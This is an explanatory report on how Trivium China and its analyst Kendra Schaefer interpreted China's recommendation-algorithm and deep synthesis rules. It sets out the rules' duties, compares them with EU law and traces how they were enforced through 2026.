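# Trivium China's analysis of China's recommendation algorithm and deep synthesis rules

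## Trivium China, the regulator and the two sets of rules

China brought two sets of binding rules on algorithms into force in 2022 and early 2023. The first governs recommendation algorithms, the software that picks the videos a person sees, the products that come up in a search and the next order a delivery rider carries. The second governs deep synthesis, the Chinese legal term for generating or altering text, images, sound and video by machine. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Sheehan (2024) calls China the first country with detailed, binding regulations on some of the most common uses of AI. Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, explained the rules to foreign readers as they appeared. Its public explanations came mainly from Kendra Schaefer, who leads its research on technology policy.

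### Trivium China and Kendra Schaefer

Andrew Polk, Trey McArver and Ether Yin founded Trivium in 2017, with a few people in one small office and a free newsletter. Seven years later it had 30 analysts, according to Trivium China's *A new day, a new platform*, and an undated page on its advisory services puts the team at 40. The firm has offices in Beijing, Shanghai and Washington. Its clients are multinational companies and international investors, according to the China-Britain Business Council's profile *Trey McArver*, and the firm says they also include public-sector decision-makers. Clients pay for newsletters, long reports, briefings, lists of the Chinese officials and organisations that matter to their business, or an analyst on retainer.

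Every weekday, Trivium China says, its analysts go through hundreds of Chinese-language sources: national policy documents, reports from state-affiliated think tanks, press conferences, and comments by legal scholars and advisers who influence policy. They select the developments that may affect each client's operations. The analysis is mostly qualitative. It uses only public material, so anyone who reads Chinese can check Trivium's account of a regulation against the original text. The method is weaker on enforcement, because a regulator who settles a matter with a company in a private meeting may leave no public record.

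Schaefer is a partner in the firm and has been in China since 2002. She has consulted on more than 150 digital projects for small firms and multinationals, according to *Kendra Schaefer*, a short biography from the Hinrich Foundation. Her team briefs investors, companies and governments on Chinese technology regulation, state data projects and the social credit system. She is also chief editor of Tech Blips, Trivium's daily policy brief for paying readers.

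Trivium China has a commercial interest in its subject, because its analysis of Chinese regulation is worth more when clients believe that a new rule is important, unusual and hard to follow without help. The firm promises neutrality, and clients who act on a bad reading can leave, so this interest does not make the analysis wrong. It is a reason for some care with larger claims, such as that a rule is the strictest in the world, because they are harder to check than a statement of what an article requires.

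### The regulator and the rank of its rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's main internet regulator and also its censor. The government set it up in May 2011 as the State Internet Information Office. According to Lingua Sinica's *Cyberspace Administration of China*, it is now the executive arm of a Communist Party commission on cyber affairs that Xi Jinping chairs, and its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's propaganda department. Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese digital policy at Leiden University, told Kuo (2023), in *In a League of Its Own*, that the CAC houses the secretariat of that commission, whose members include the heads of all the important party and state bodies.

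This position gives the CAC more weight than its formal powers suggest. In July 2021 it opened its first cybersecurity review, against the ride-hailing company DiDi, two days after DiDi raised US$4.4 billion on the New York stock market. The CAC cited unspecified data and security risks and stopped DiDi from registering new users during the review, according to *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy.

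According to Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, the CAC exists to control online content, so it was the natural body to write both sets of rules. It issued each draft alone, then brought in other ministries to sign the final text, which gave them a stake in the rules and gave the CAC help with enforcement. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security signed both sets. The State Administration for Market Regulation, which handles competition and consumer matters, signed only the recommendation rules.

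Both texts are departmental rules, which rank low in Chinese law. Du (2020) sorts Chinese legislation into four levels: the constitution, laws, administrative regulations, and, at the bottom, departmental rules together with local legislation. The rank depends on who issues the text. According to the Library of Congress (2014), the State Council, China's cabinet, makes administrative regulations, which the premier signs. Departments under the council make departmental rules, which their heads sign.

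The rules' low rank limits the fines they can set. Under the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021), if a higher law already punishes the conduct, a department may only fill in details. If no higher law exists, the department may create warnings, public criticism and fines up to a limit that the State Council sets. The State Council's *国务院关于进一步贯彻实施《中华人民共和国行政处罚法》的通知* (2021), a circular issued on 15 November, set that limit at 100,000 yuan, about US$16,000 at the time. It allows up to 200,000 yuan for violations with harmful consequences for life, health or financial security. Higher fines need the State Council's approval.

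The CAC adopted the recommendation rules one day after the date of that circular. These rules set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and the maximum equals the ordinary limit. The deep synthesis rules set no fines and refer to other laws instead. Fines of this size are trivial for a large platform, but heavier penalties in higher-ranking laws still apply. The CAC can also put pressure on companies in ways that cost them far more than a fine, as it did with DiDi.

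### What counts as a recommendation algorithm or deep synthesis

"Recommendation" suggests a feed of suggested videos. The legal definition is much wider. Article 2 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Internet Information Service Algorithm Recommendation Management Regulations* (2022) covers the use of algorithms to provide information to users and names five types, to which everyday examples are easy to attach:

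- generation and synthesis, such as software that writes a news item or makes an image;
- personalised push, such as a video feed built around one viewer's habits;
- sorting and selection, such as a list of trending topics;
- retrieval and filtering, such as a search engine;
- scheduling and decision-making, such as the system that assigns orders to delivery riders.

The last type is why a regulation from an internet censor came to include protections for gig workers. Sheehan points out that the term "artificial intelligence" does not occur in the text. The definition depends on what the software does for the user, not how it works, so a simple sorting formula can fall under the rules as easily as a large neural network.

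Article 23 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022) defines deep synthesis as technology that uses generative algorithms, including deep learning and virtual reality, to produce text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. It gives six groups of examples, which are worded more clearly in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022): text, including question-and-answer dialogue; voices; music and other sound; faces and other biometric features in images and video; all other image and video content; and digital characters and virtual scenes. The list is open-ended and covers editing as well as generation, so it includes tools for restoring old photographs as well as face-swapping apps.

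The original worry was deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people. The Chinese technology company Tencent promoted "deep synthesis" as a milder name, and regulators adopted it. The wider term also covers most of what people now call generative AI, though the ministers signed the rules five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The two definitions overlap because "generation and synthesis" is already the first of the five types of recommendation algorithm. The CAC built on this overlap by applying the registration procedure in the recommendation rules to deep synthesis providers that have to register. These providers use the same algorithm registry, an online system where companies file details of their algorithms.

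### The public opinion test

A provider of either kind of service must file with the registry if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". Recommendation services and new deep synthesis products that fit this description also need a security assessment under other national regulations. Both requirements therefore depend on what the phrase means, but neither set of rules defines it.

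The CAC had already defined it in a November 2018 regulation on security assessments, which Creemers translated in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). Article 2 lists forums, blogs, microblogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, public accounts, short video, live streaming, information sharing and mini-apps (small programs that run inside a larger app). It adds "corresponding functions", so a shopping or map app with a chat group could qualify on that feature alone. A second clause covers any other service that gives the public a channel for its opinions or could incite people to "engage in specific activities", and neither clause sets a minimum number of users.

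It is hard to think of a popular consumer app that clearly falls outside this. A company in doubt has good reason to file, because the CAC decides what the words mean and failure to file is punishable. The breadth also lets officials bring a new kind of service into the registry without amending the rules. Creemers saw a political purpose in the 2018 text, and wrote in his foreword that the potential for destabilising public opinion or mobilising the public online is a key element in how the Chinese government defines cybersecurity.

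The test selects algorithms for inspection in a way that fits some of the rules' aims badly. An algorithm that sets riders' delivery times can seriously harm workers without having much to do with public opinion. A company that falls outside the test still has duties towards users, workers and consumers, but it doesn't have to make the filing, so officials don't look as closely at how its algorithm works.

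### Timeline

The CAC released the draft recommendation rules on 27 August 2021 and took public comments until 26 September, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2021). Rahmat Lim's *China seeks to regulate deep synthesis services and technology* (2023), a law firm briefing, gives the equivalent dates for the deep synthesis rules.

| Step | Recommendation rules | Deep synthesis rules |
|---|---|---|
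| Draft for comment | 27 August 2021 | 28 January 2022 |
| Final text published | 4 January 2022 | 11 December 2022 |
| In force | 1 March 2022 | 10 January 2023 |

The recommendation rules took about six months to go from draft to taking effect, and the deep synthesis rules took almost a year. Writers date the rules differently. Sheehan calls the recommendation rules the "2021" regulation because ministers signed them on 31 December 2021, four days before publication. Both sets were still in use in March 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and three other agencies issued labelling requirements for AI-generated content. The CAC's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites both sets as part of its legal basis.

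### What Trivium and Schaefer said in public

Trivium China's *Quick take* (2021), published the day the first draft came out, said that the CAC had "made history" with possibly the strictest and most comprehensive regulations on recommendation algorithms anywhere. It then listed what they covered, from targeted advertising to product searches, but the text available without a subscription cuts off mid-word in a mention of delivery schedules. Trivium China's *Is ByteDance exporting Chinese algorithm governance standards?* (2021) cuts off just as early. Non-subscribers can read that TikTok, ByteDance's international video app, had announced changes to its recommendation system, but not Trivium's answer to the question in the title. Trivium's partners have written of an "inherent tension" between charging for their work and giving it away.

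Schaefer's own statements are much fuller. On 27 August 2021 she went through the draft in a Twitter thread under her own name, and The China Project's *Editor’s note for Friday, August 27, 2021* (2021) relayed the main points. She concluded that Chinese technology regulation had "gone beyond" the EU's data rules. Lincoln Daily News' *China swoops on algorithms in latest tech clampdown* carried the same sentence almost word for word. The China Project called her a tech analyst without naming her employer, while the Lincoln Daily News report introduced her as head of tech policy research at Trivium.

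Schaefer's threads and interviews are therefore evidence of her own views, and only publications under the firm's name are evidence of Trivium's. The two are probably close, since she runs the team. But a thread leaves little room for qualifications, and the paid notes may have contained some that the public never saw. Her first thread was also about a draft, and the CAC published the final text more than four months later.

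## What the recommendation rules required of companies

Schaefer picked out six duties in the draft, according to The China Project's excerpts from a thread Schaefer posted on 27 August 2021. All six are in the final text, though not all at the same strength. The table gives each duty's article in both versions and shows whether the final rules set their own fine for a breach. Toner, Creemers and Webster translated both the draft (2021, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)*) and the final text (2022, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*).

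| Duty | Draft | Final text | Own fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users see and delete their tags | Art. 15 | Art. 17 | Yes |
| Let users opt out of personalisation | Art. 15 | Art. 17 | Yes |
| Keep certain keywords out of user tags | Art. 10 | Art. 10 | Yes |
| Protect minors | Art. 16 | Art. 18 | No |
| Protect delivery workers and drivers | Art. 17 | Art. 20 | No |
| No unreasonable price differences | Art. 18 | Art. 21 | No |

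Where the last column has "No", officials applying Article 32 rely on other laws and regulations for the penalty. Protection for minors, workers and shoppers therefore depends on how well those laws cover the case.

### The six duties

A user tag is a keyword, such as "fishing" or "new parent", that a platform attaches to a person's profile and uses to choose what to recommend. Article 17 requires companies to let users select or delete the tags that target their personal characteristics. Schaefer's reading that users must also be able to see these tags is fair, even though the article doesn't explicitly require it, because users can't delete a tag without seeing it first.

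Companies must let users opt out, either by offering a version of the service that ignores personal characteristics or by providing a convenient switch that turns algorithmic recommendation off. The draft set no fine for refusing to do this, but the final text added one. In an interview used in ChinaTalk's *Is China showing us the way in regulating algorithms?*, Creemers traced the off switch to an earlier Chinese consumer law, from 2019.

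Schaefer also noted limits on the keywords that platforms may collect. The draft barred companies from using unlawful or harmful information as tags and from setting up "discriminatory or biased" tags. The final text keeps only the first ban, a change that Webster flagged in his notes to the translation. A tag that singles people out by home province, for instance, would not break Article 10 unless the keyword itself is unlawful or harmful.

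Article 18 bars companies from pushing content that could lead minors to copy unsafe acts or pick up bad habits, and from using recommendations to get them addicted. Companies must also make it easy for minors to find suitable content, for example through a special mode.

According to The China Project's summary, the rules forbid algorithms from dictating "brutal work conditions" for drivers and couriers. This describes the provision's purpose better than its content, which is much milder. The draft told companies to "establish and perfect" their algorithms for assigning orders, pay, working time and rewards, and to protect workers' rights. The final version names pay, rest and vacation among those rights but sets no maximum hours, minimum delivery time or pay floor. The pressure for the provision came from outside the government. A case study by the Carnegie Endowment (2022) credits food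 delivery drivers, investigative journalists and academics with helping to shape it.

In DigiChina's *Experts Examine China’s Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), Paul Triolo, then at the Paulson Institute, described platforms charging more to returning customers, owners of expensive phones and people whose purchases suggested a large budget. Article 21, on pricing, bans "unreasonably differentiated treatment" of this kind. It doesn't define "unreasonable", so it's unclear whether, for example, a discount for new customers is lawful.

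### What changed between draft and final text

In January 2022 Schaefer compared the two versions in a second thread. Two of the changes she pointed to are clearly new articles. Article 13 bans using algorithms to generate fake news, and Article 19 requires services to consider older people's needs and watch for fraud against them. Article 13 also requires online news services to have a licence and forbids them to carry news from organisations outside a range set by the state, so carrying even a true story from an unapproved outlet violates the article.

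She was also right that the top fine rose from 30,000 to 100,000 yuan, but this is little evidence of the CAC's attitude to algorithms. Creemers wrote in DigiChina's collection, on the day the draft came out, that ministries had been unable to set fines above 30,000 yuan for such violations since 1996, and that a revised penalty law would probably lift the limit. The State Council raised the limit that November, and the top fine rose with it.

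She also pointed to disclosure by default, which was only partly new. Article 14 of the draft already required companies to tell users about their recommendation services and publish the basic principles, without waiting for a request. The change concerns algorithms with a major influence on users' rights and interests. Under the draft, users who believed an algorithm had affected them in this way could demand an explanation and a remedy. Under the final Article 17, the company "shall give an explanation and bear related liability", whether or not anyone asks, but users no longer have an explicit right to demand a remedy.

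Schaefer's last point was that the draft let users "choose, revise, or delete" their tags, but the final text leaves out "revise" (or "modify"). She gave a technical explanation, and one could apply if a platform matches people to videos through a fixed list of tags. The platform can easily remove a tag, but one that a user has rewritten may not match anything on the list.

Article 12 of the draft rules required companies to filter out repeated content and break up runs of similar items, but the final version only encourages them to do so.

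### A short-video app under the rules

Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, chooses one video after another to keep the viewer watching. In its settings, an app like this would need a switch for personalisation that users can find easily, a page where they can see and delete their tags, and a way to submit complaints. It would also have to publish a plain account of how its recommendations work and provide a suitable service for minors.

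The rule on tags is harder to make effective, because a company could follow it exactly and leave the feed much as it was. If a user deletes "fishing", the app must stop using that tag, but it may still have a record that the user watched forty fishing videos to the end. Helen Toner, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued in DigiChina's collection that explicit tags are a small part of how Douyin decides what to show, and that viewing time, followed accounts and clicked links matter at least as much. TikTok already let users download their data, which gave them a spreadsheet with thousands of rows of video IDs and watch times.

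An app must feature "mainstream" content prominently on its front page and in its trending lists, let staff intervene manually, and label unlabeled machine-generated content. Article 8 also bans algorithmic models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Toner asked how that ban could be compatible with an app designed to hold attention. Article 8 gives no measure, such as hours of use, for judging whether a model breaks the ban.

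Apps added the switches for turning off algorithmic recommendations, but they could be hard to find. A Chinese commentary in CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, written as the rules took effect, describes tests on the question-and-answer site Zhihu and the shopping site Taobao. The writer, who works in IT and was looking for the switches, still took some time to find them in several major apps. The commentary suggests that regulators consider requiring consent before personalisation starts, because a switch is of little use if most users cannot find it.

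Companies could extend changes of this kind to their apps abroad with little extra work. In December 2021, when TikTok announced new options for its recommendations, Trivium China pointed out that TikTok and Douyin share a code base. That makes it plausible that ByteDance reused work done for China, but it doesn't establish that the Chinese rules were the reason for TikTok's new options.

### Had China "gone beyond" EU data rules?

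Schaefer's best-known judgement compared the draft with "data regulations in the EU". In August 2021, that mainly meant the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which had applied since 2018. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's closer counterpart to the draft, was still a proposal. It has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to other services since February 2024.

| | China's recommendation rules | GDPR | DSA |
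|---|---|---|---|
| Opting out | Option without personal targeting, or an off switch | Absolute right to stop profiling for direct marketing; weaker right for other profiling | Very large platforms must offer an option without profiling |
| Explanation | Basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms | Logic behind certain fully automated decisions | Main parameters, in the terms of service |
| Algorithmic pricing and dispatch of workers | Articles 20 and 21 | No specific article | No specific article |
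| Highest fine | 100,000 yuan | €20 million or 4% of world turnover, whichever is higher | 6% of world turnover |

Kyle Freeman, a partner at the consultancy Dezan Shira, said in *Beijing's new algorithm laws are a global first* (Barrett, 2021) that the proposals went far beyond the GDPR's scope. She was right about the subject matter. *Understanding China's Draft Algorithm Regulations* (The Diplomat, 2021) called the GDPR the model for data protection but found a void in the regulation of algorithms. Trivium China's note on the day of the draft compared it only with other rules on recommendation algorithms, and qualified the comparison with "possibly".

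The claim fails on the strength of the protection. The GDPR's fines can hurt a large company, unlike those in the Chinese rules, although China's separate Personal Information Protection Law allows much larger fines than those rules do. The GDPR also binds most public authorities. Creemers noted that the Chinese draft covered internet services but was not meant for algorithms used by government bodies, part of a pattern in which Chinese law strengthens people's rights against companies but avoids giving them enforceable rights against the state.

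The DSA has since closed much of the gap. Like the Chinese rules, it makes the largest platforms assess their own systems. It also requires them to pay for independent audits and to open data to qualified researchers, neither of which the Chinese rules require. China still covers prices and gig work in the same text as video feeds, while the EU dealt with platform workers in a separate directive in 2024. China's lead on general recommendation rules for large platforms lasted about a year and a half.

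Creemers took a similar view to Schaefer's at the time. In a tweet that The China Project printed beside her thread, he called China "a thought and regulatory leader" in many of these fields, but acknowledged "profound (and justified) issues" with many of its solutions. He argued that the West could also have regulated YouTube or Twitter for political balance, as many democracies regulate broadcasters, but had chosen not to.

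Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, drew the opposite lesson from the same thread. In *China's New Internet Regulations, Building On Western Internet Regulations*, he argued that China wants transparency so that it can control what algorithms recommend and frighten companies away from content it dislikes. He saw the rules as building on Western internet laws. His objection is weak against the public disclosure required by Article 16, which is mainly for users, because a general description gives officials little they could not get otherwise. It is stronger against the transparency owed to officials, which includes the technical support and data companies must give inspectors under Article 28 and the details they must file with the registry.

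### Half consumer rights, half content control

A year after the draft, Schaefer told McGregor (2022), in *China’s Big Tech built some of the world’s most powerful algorithms*, that half of the regulations dealt with "very positive consumer rights issues" and half with "tightening content control online". Articles 6 to 22 hold most of the duties on companies, and they sort roughly like this:

- Nine mainly protect users, consumers or workers: Articles 8, 12 and 16 to 22.
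- Five mainly control content: Articles 6, 9, 10, 11 and 13.
- Article 14 does both. It bans fake likes and rigged rankings, and also the use of algorithms to influence public opinion.
- Article 7 deals with internal management and Article 15 with unfair competition.

This count finds more protection provisions than control provisions. Adding Articles 24 and 27, on filing and security assessments, to the control side makes the two nearly even, though those articles apply only to services that meet the public opinion test. "Half and half" is therefore a roughly accurate description of the text. VentureBeat's *What we can learn from China’s proposed AI regulations* also gave the draft a mixed review, welcoming its transparency and privacy controls but warning of more government power over online information.

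The halves did not start out equal, because the party's long-standing concern about online content first prompted the rules, according to Sheehan's paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2024). They also overlap. Article 18 protects children from dangerous stunts, but it also lets officials decide what violates "social morals". Creemers described this as paternalism about the morality of online services, which is largely absent from European and American regulation. He also considered the content articles new because they dealt with the order in which people see material, whereas Chinese censorship had removed material and propaganda had supplied it. Parents may welcome this power when it keeps a harmful video away from a child, but it can also push a news story out of sight.

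### Enforcement since 2022

Toner expected the right to an explanation to be hard to enforce, because researchers were still poor at explaining what complex algorithms do. According to the commentary that CSIS translated, an inspector can read the weight that a simple statistical model gives each piece of information about a user. But a deep neural network recombines the information through many layers, and the values in between often correspond to nothing in the real world. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at ABI Research, told Barrett that an algorithm is unlike a car, which inspectors can drive into a wall to see whether it is safe.

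Under Article 31, officials first warn or publicly criticize the company and order it to correct the problem. They fine it only if it refuses or the case is serious.

The largest public push was a joint campaign that the four agencies behind the rules began on 24 November 2024. According to TechNode's *Chinese authorities issue notice to regulate online platform algorithms* (2024), it targeted repetitive feeds that create "information cocoons", manipulation of trending topics, harm to gig workers and higher prices for loyal customers. Lim (2024) reported in *Beijing's internet censors have a new target* that companies had until the end of the year to inspect themselves, and that officials would evaluate the results in January and could demand further changes by 14 February 2025.

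Some of the notice's demands were more specific than the 2022 rules. Platforms had to disclose how they estimate delivery times and plan routes, and deal promptly with appeals from couriers delayed by accidents or severe weather, according to China Daily. According to a summary on the AI platform Hugging Face, the notice also banned forcing tags on users. But the 2022 rules had already addressed most of the underlying problems. The agencies still considered these problems typical almost three years later, which suggests that routine enforcement had been weak. Information cocoons are a partial exception, since Article 12 had made the remedy voluntary.

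In May 2025 the CAC reported some results but also continuing problems, from poorly working features to low-quality recommended content, and promised stricter oversight, according to MLex's *Chinese regulator to escalate oversight of online recommendation algorithms* (2025). That August, Beijing's internet regulator ordered large platforms to publish the principles, aims and mechanisms of their algorithms, which Article 16 had required since March 2022. Douyin, Kuaishou, Baidu, Weibo, Meituan and Didi were in the first batch, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025). Such statements tell users how a service works in general, while Toner's doubt was about explaining what an algorithm had done to a particular person.

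Delivery work has seen more tangible change. In 2025 the main platforms introduced measures against fatigue, and Meituan began logging riders off after 12 hours of deliveries. One rider told *Workers' Daily* that the system had cut him off more than 200 times in just over a year and that he was now less tired (Jiang and Gan, 2026). Paying riders per delivery still rewards long days, and the experts in the article wanted a more flexible limit that also took account of riders' wish to earn. The 2022 rules set no limit on riders' hours, so they contributed to these changes indirectly at most.

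In January 2026 the CAC issued a trial "negative list" of algorithm practices for services such as food delivery, ride-hailing, freight and online travel. On 3 February it called platforms to a meeting and demanded that they implement the list, according to Trivium China's *CAC unveils algorithm negative list for life services platforms* (2026). MLex's *China tightens algorithm oversight of lifestyle platforms with new push* (2026) reported that nineteen major platforms attended. Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026) reported that in May the CAC claimed tangible progress but promised more regulation of discriminatory order allocation, unfair prices and excessive delivery penalties.

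Other rules now support the articles that have no fine of their own. Since 1 February 2026, online marketplaces have not been allowed to use their platform rules to practise price discrimination based on customer data, according to 环球网's *2月起,这些新规将影响你我生活*. Antitrust guidelines issued the same month list price discrimination and algorithmic collusion among eight high-risk practices, according to Caixin's *China Takes Aim at Online Platforms’ Monopolistic Practices* (2026).

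The labour ministry published a 54-article draft of rules for gig workers on 8 October 2026. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes First Dedicated Rules to Protect Gig Workers, Regulate Platform Algorithms*, the draft would require platforms to explain their algorithms to workers and to have a person review any decision to ban an account or stop assigning work. Article 20 of the recommendation rules does not require a comparable review.

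In a December 2026 article for the party journal *Qiushi*, CAC director Zhuang Rongwen counted a "one-click" function for breaking out of information cocoons among the regulator's achievements. He still listed the original problems of cocoons, addiction and algorithmic bias among those that come with the use of algorithms.

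## What the deep synthesis rules required and how they would be enforced

Schaefer explained the draft deep synthesis rules in an 18-part thread in early February 2022, days after the CAC released them. She summarized them as requiring synthetic content to be "trackable, controllable, and legal". Those words cover most of the text, but the draft also requires visible labels and consent from people whose faces or voices someone edits, which matter as much to ordinary users.

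Her article numbers come from the draft, which Creemers translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022). The CAC rearranged the text and changed some of the duties before publishing the final version that December.

| Duty | Draft | Final text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No illegal content | Art. 6 | Art. 6 | Adds harm to the nation's image; bans fake news instead of all "false information" |
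| Real-name users | Art. 9 | Art. 9 | Lists accepted forms of identification |
| Review of inputs and results | Art. 10 | Art. 10 | Adds a duty to report to officials |
| Consent for edited faces and voices | Art. 12 | Art. 14 | Covers all such editing, not only "significant" editing |
| Hidden markers | Art. 13 | Art. 16 | Drops the stated aim of tracing content |
| Visible labels | Art. 14 | Art. 17 | Compulsory only where content might mislead the public |
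| Halting unlabelled content | Art. 15 | None | Dropped |
| App store checks | Art. 16 | Art. 13 | Little change |
| Refuting rumours | Art. 17 | Art. 11 | Little change |
| No removal of labels | None | Art. 18 | New |
| Penalties | Art. 22 | Art. 22 | Drops the fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |

### Trackable, controllable, legal

The rules make content traceable by tying each file to a service and each account to a person. Providers must verify users by phone number, identity card or a similar method, and may not let unverified users publish. They must also put a technical marker in everything their users make and keep logs. An official who finds a suspicious clip can use the marker to identify the service that made it, then ask that service which user was responsible. The draft stated this purpose, but only required providers to be able to recognise and trace their own content.

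Article 10 requires providers to review what users enter and what the software produces, by machine or by hand, and to keep a database of features that identify illegal and harmful material. They must warn, restrict or remove users who break the rules. If false information gets out, Article 11 requires them to refute and report it. App stores must check that an app has completed its security assessment and filing, and can refuse or remove one that breaks state rules.

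The word "legal" adds few new prohibitions, because Article 6 mostly forbids using deep synthesis for things that other laws already forbid by any means. A defamatory fake video, for example, is treated much like a defamatory article. The fake-news ban matches the one the CAC added to the recommendation rules in January 2022.

The rules on visible labels also apply to lawful content. In AGORA's copy of the final text, Article 17 covers chatbots and writing tools that simulate a person, synthetic or imitated voices, generated or swapped faces, realistic virtual scenes, and any other service that significantly alters content. The draft required a label on all of these and specified where it should go, for example, as a spoken notice in an audio file. The final version requires a conspicuous label in a "reasonable" place, and only if the service might confuse or mislead the public. Other services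 only have to give users a way to add a label.

### A cloned voice, from sign-up to upload

Suppose a company runs a voice-cloning app on a model licensed from another firm. The final text calls that second firm a "technical supporter" and gives it its own duties. Both firms must keep training data secure. Because the tool imitates human voices, the firms that provide it must also assess its security or hire a professional body to do so. The app store checks the paperwork before listing the app.

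A user signs up for a voice-cloning app with a mobile number, which the company verifies, and uploads a minute of a colleague's speech. The app has to prompt the user to tell the colleague and get their separate consent. The user then types a script, and the company reviews both the script and the resulting audio. If the script is a fake announcement from a bank, the company must act on it, keep a record, report it to the authorities and take measures against the account. If the script is harmless, the company adds the hidden marker. It also adds a label that listeners will notice, because an imitated voice could easily mislead them.

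The user then posts the file on a video platform. Article 18 forbids anyone to remove the marker or the label. Since September 2025, the user must also declare that the audio is AI-generated. The platform must check the file for hidden data and add its own notice.

Schaefer pointed out that the rules put pressure on several actors at once. An app store may still ask a careless app company for its filing, and a dishonest user may still face the platform's checks, but the colleague depends almost entirely on the user's honesty.

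### The consent clause

Schaefer singled out this clause as "wishy-washy". In the Chinese original, the draft requires the company to prompt the user, who then has to notify the person and ask for consent. A pop-up with a box to tick would probably be enough. The English translation is less clear, and readers could think the company itself must obtain consent.

The final text did not fix this. It extends the duty to technical supporters and to minor edits, but the company still only has to prompt users to get consent. Caixin's *China to Set Rules for Creating 'Deepfakes'* (2022) correctly described the duty as informing users that they need permission. Quartz reported that companies have to get the consent themselves, which would be a much stronger protection than the one in Article 14. Nobody has to show the company proof of consent, and the person whose voice is copied may never find out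 about it, in which case they can't use the complaints channel that Article 12 requires.

The CAC also removed a sentence from the draft that confirmed civil liability for harm to others. General civil law still applies, so the removal mainly makes the rules less clear. A ruling reported in China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) places responsibility on the user, as the consent clause does.

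### Why China could enforce the rules

In a note that CNBC quoted in December 2022, Schaefer wrote that China could impose such rules because it already had systems to control what circulated online and regulators to enforce those controls.

The text supports her view, because very few of its mechanisms are new. Real-name accounts, databases of banned material, complaint channels and the algorithm registry all existed before. Under Article 21, officials who find a serious security risk can require a provider to suspend updates or stop registering new users, as the CAC had done to DiDi in 2021. Rules on online audio and video had also required labels since January 2020 for inauthentic material made with deep learning or virtual reality, according to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, a mid-2026 review from the Oxford China Policy Lab. A government without real-name accounts could still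 pass a labelling law, but would find it much harder to trace a file to a person.

Her argument works better for removing content than for labelling it. Censors know what a banned slogan looks like, but a platform that has to label synthetic clips must first work out which clips are synthetic, and years of experience with banned topics help little with that. Chinese rules also can't make a foreign service mark its files.

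### Trust or censorship?

Schaefer read the rules as a response to a problem every country would face, the loss of trust in what people see and hear, and wrote in 2022 that censorship was not "the interesting bit." When the rules came into force, Graham Webster, who ran DigiChina, similarly argued that the world could learn from China's early attempt despite its different political system and aims (Mollman, 2023, *Should A.I.-generated deepfakes be labeled?*).

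Other commentators emphasized government control. CNBC's own article, which DP Tribune reprinted as *China is about to get tougher on deepfakes in an unprecedented way* (2022), opened with Beijing tightening its control of internet content. In *New deepfake regulations in China are a tool for social stability*, Hine and Floridi (2022) argued that the draft made platforms more responsible for preserving social stability, which could reduce online freedoms, and that it showed that the Communist Party was ready to protect itself against new technology. Quartz said that maintaining social stability also involved what was "essentially censorship" and expected deepfakes of Xi Jinping as Winnie-the-Pooh to end.

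The CAC's stated reasons support both readings, though not equally. The first reason in the explanatory note to the draft, which DigiChina reprinted in Chinese, is that the party leadership had called for rules on deepfakes. The note then describes people using the technology to spread illegal information, damage reputations and commit fraud under someone else's name, and it warns of harm to national security and social stability. It does not mention a general loss of trust. But in a February 2026 article, translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's technology bureau, lists the erosion of public trust in online information among the reasons for labelling, along with social stability and national security.

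Schaefer was right about what was new. China already banned the content that Article 6 bans, but few governments had tried broad labelling of lawful synthetic content. Her remark doesn't describe the purpose of the rules as a whole well, though. To judge a clip, a viewer only needs to know that it is synthetic, while real names, logs and traceable markers mainly help officials find the person who made it.

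Trivium later moved closer to the critics on this point. Its *CAC finalizes AI labeling rules* (2025) predicted that Chinese rules would almost certainly stress traceability more than other countries' rules, because regulators are deeply worried that AI-generated content will violate censorship rules.

The breadth of the rules is weaker evidence that China wants to control speech. Henry Ajder, an adviser on synthetic media, said in Tech Monitor's *China is about to pass the world's most comprehensive law on deepfakes* that laws take so long to pass that it makes sense to cover as many kinds of content as possible. ChatGPT's release before the rules took effect lends his argument some support.

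### The labelling measures of 2025

The 2022 rules didn't define a "conspicuous" label or give a format for the hidden marker, so a platform that received a file from another company's app had no standard mark to look for. The labelling measures of March 2025 and a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, filled this gap. According to Caixin's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025), the measures took effect on 1 September. The CAC said it aimed to "put an end to" the misuse of generative AI and the spread of false information, as quoted in Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025).

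Every AI-generated file now needs a hidden label in its metadata with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. Visible labels remain compulsory only where the public might be confused, but the standard now sets details such as their size. The standard includes a small "AI" mark for text, modelled on the trademark symbol. The company behind the voice-cloning app could replace a spoken notice with a short-long, short-short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI".

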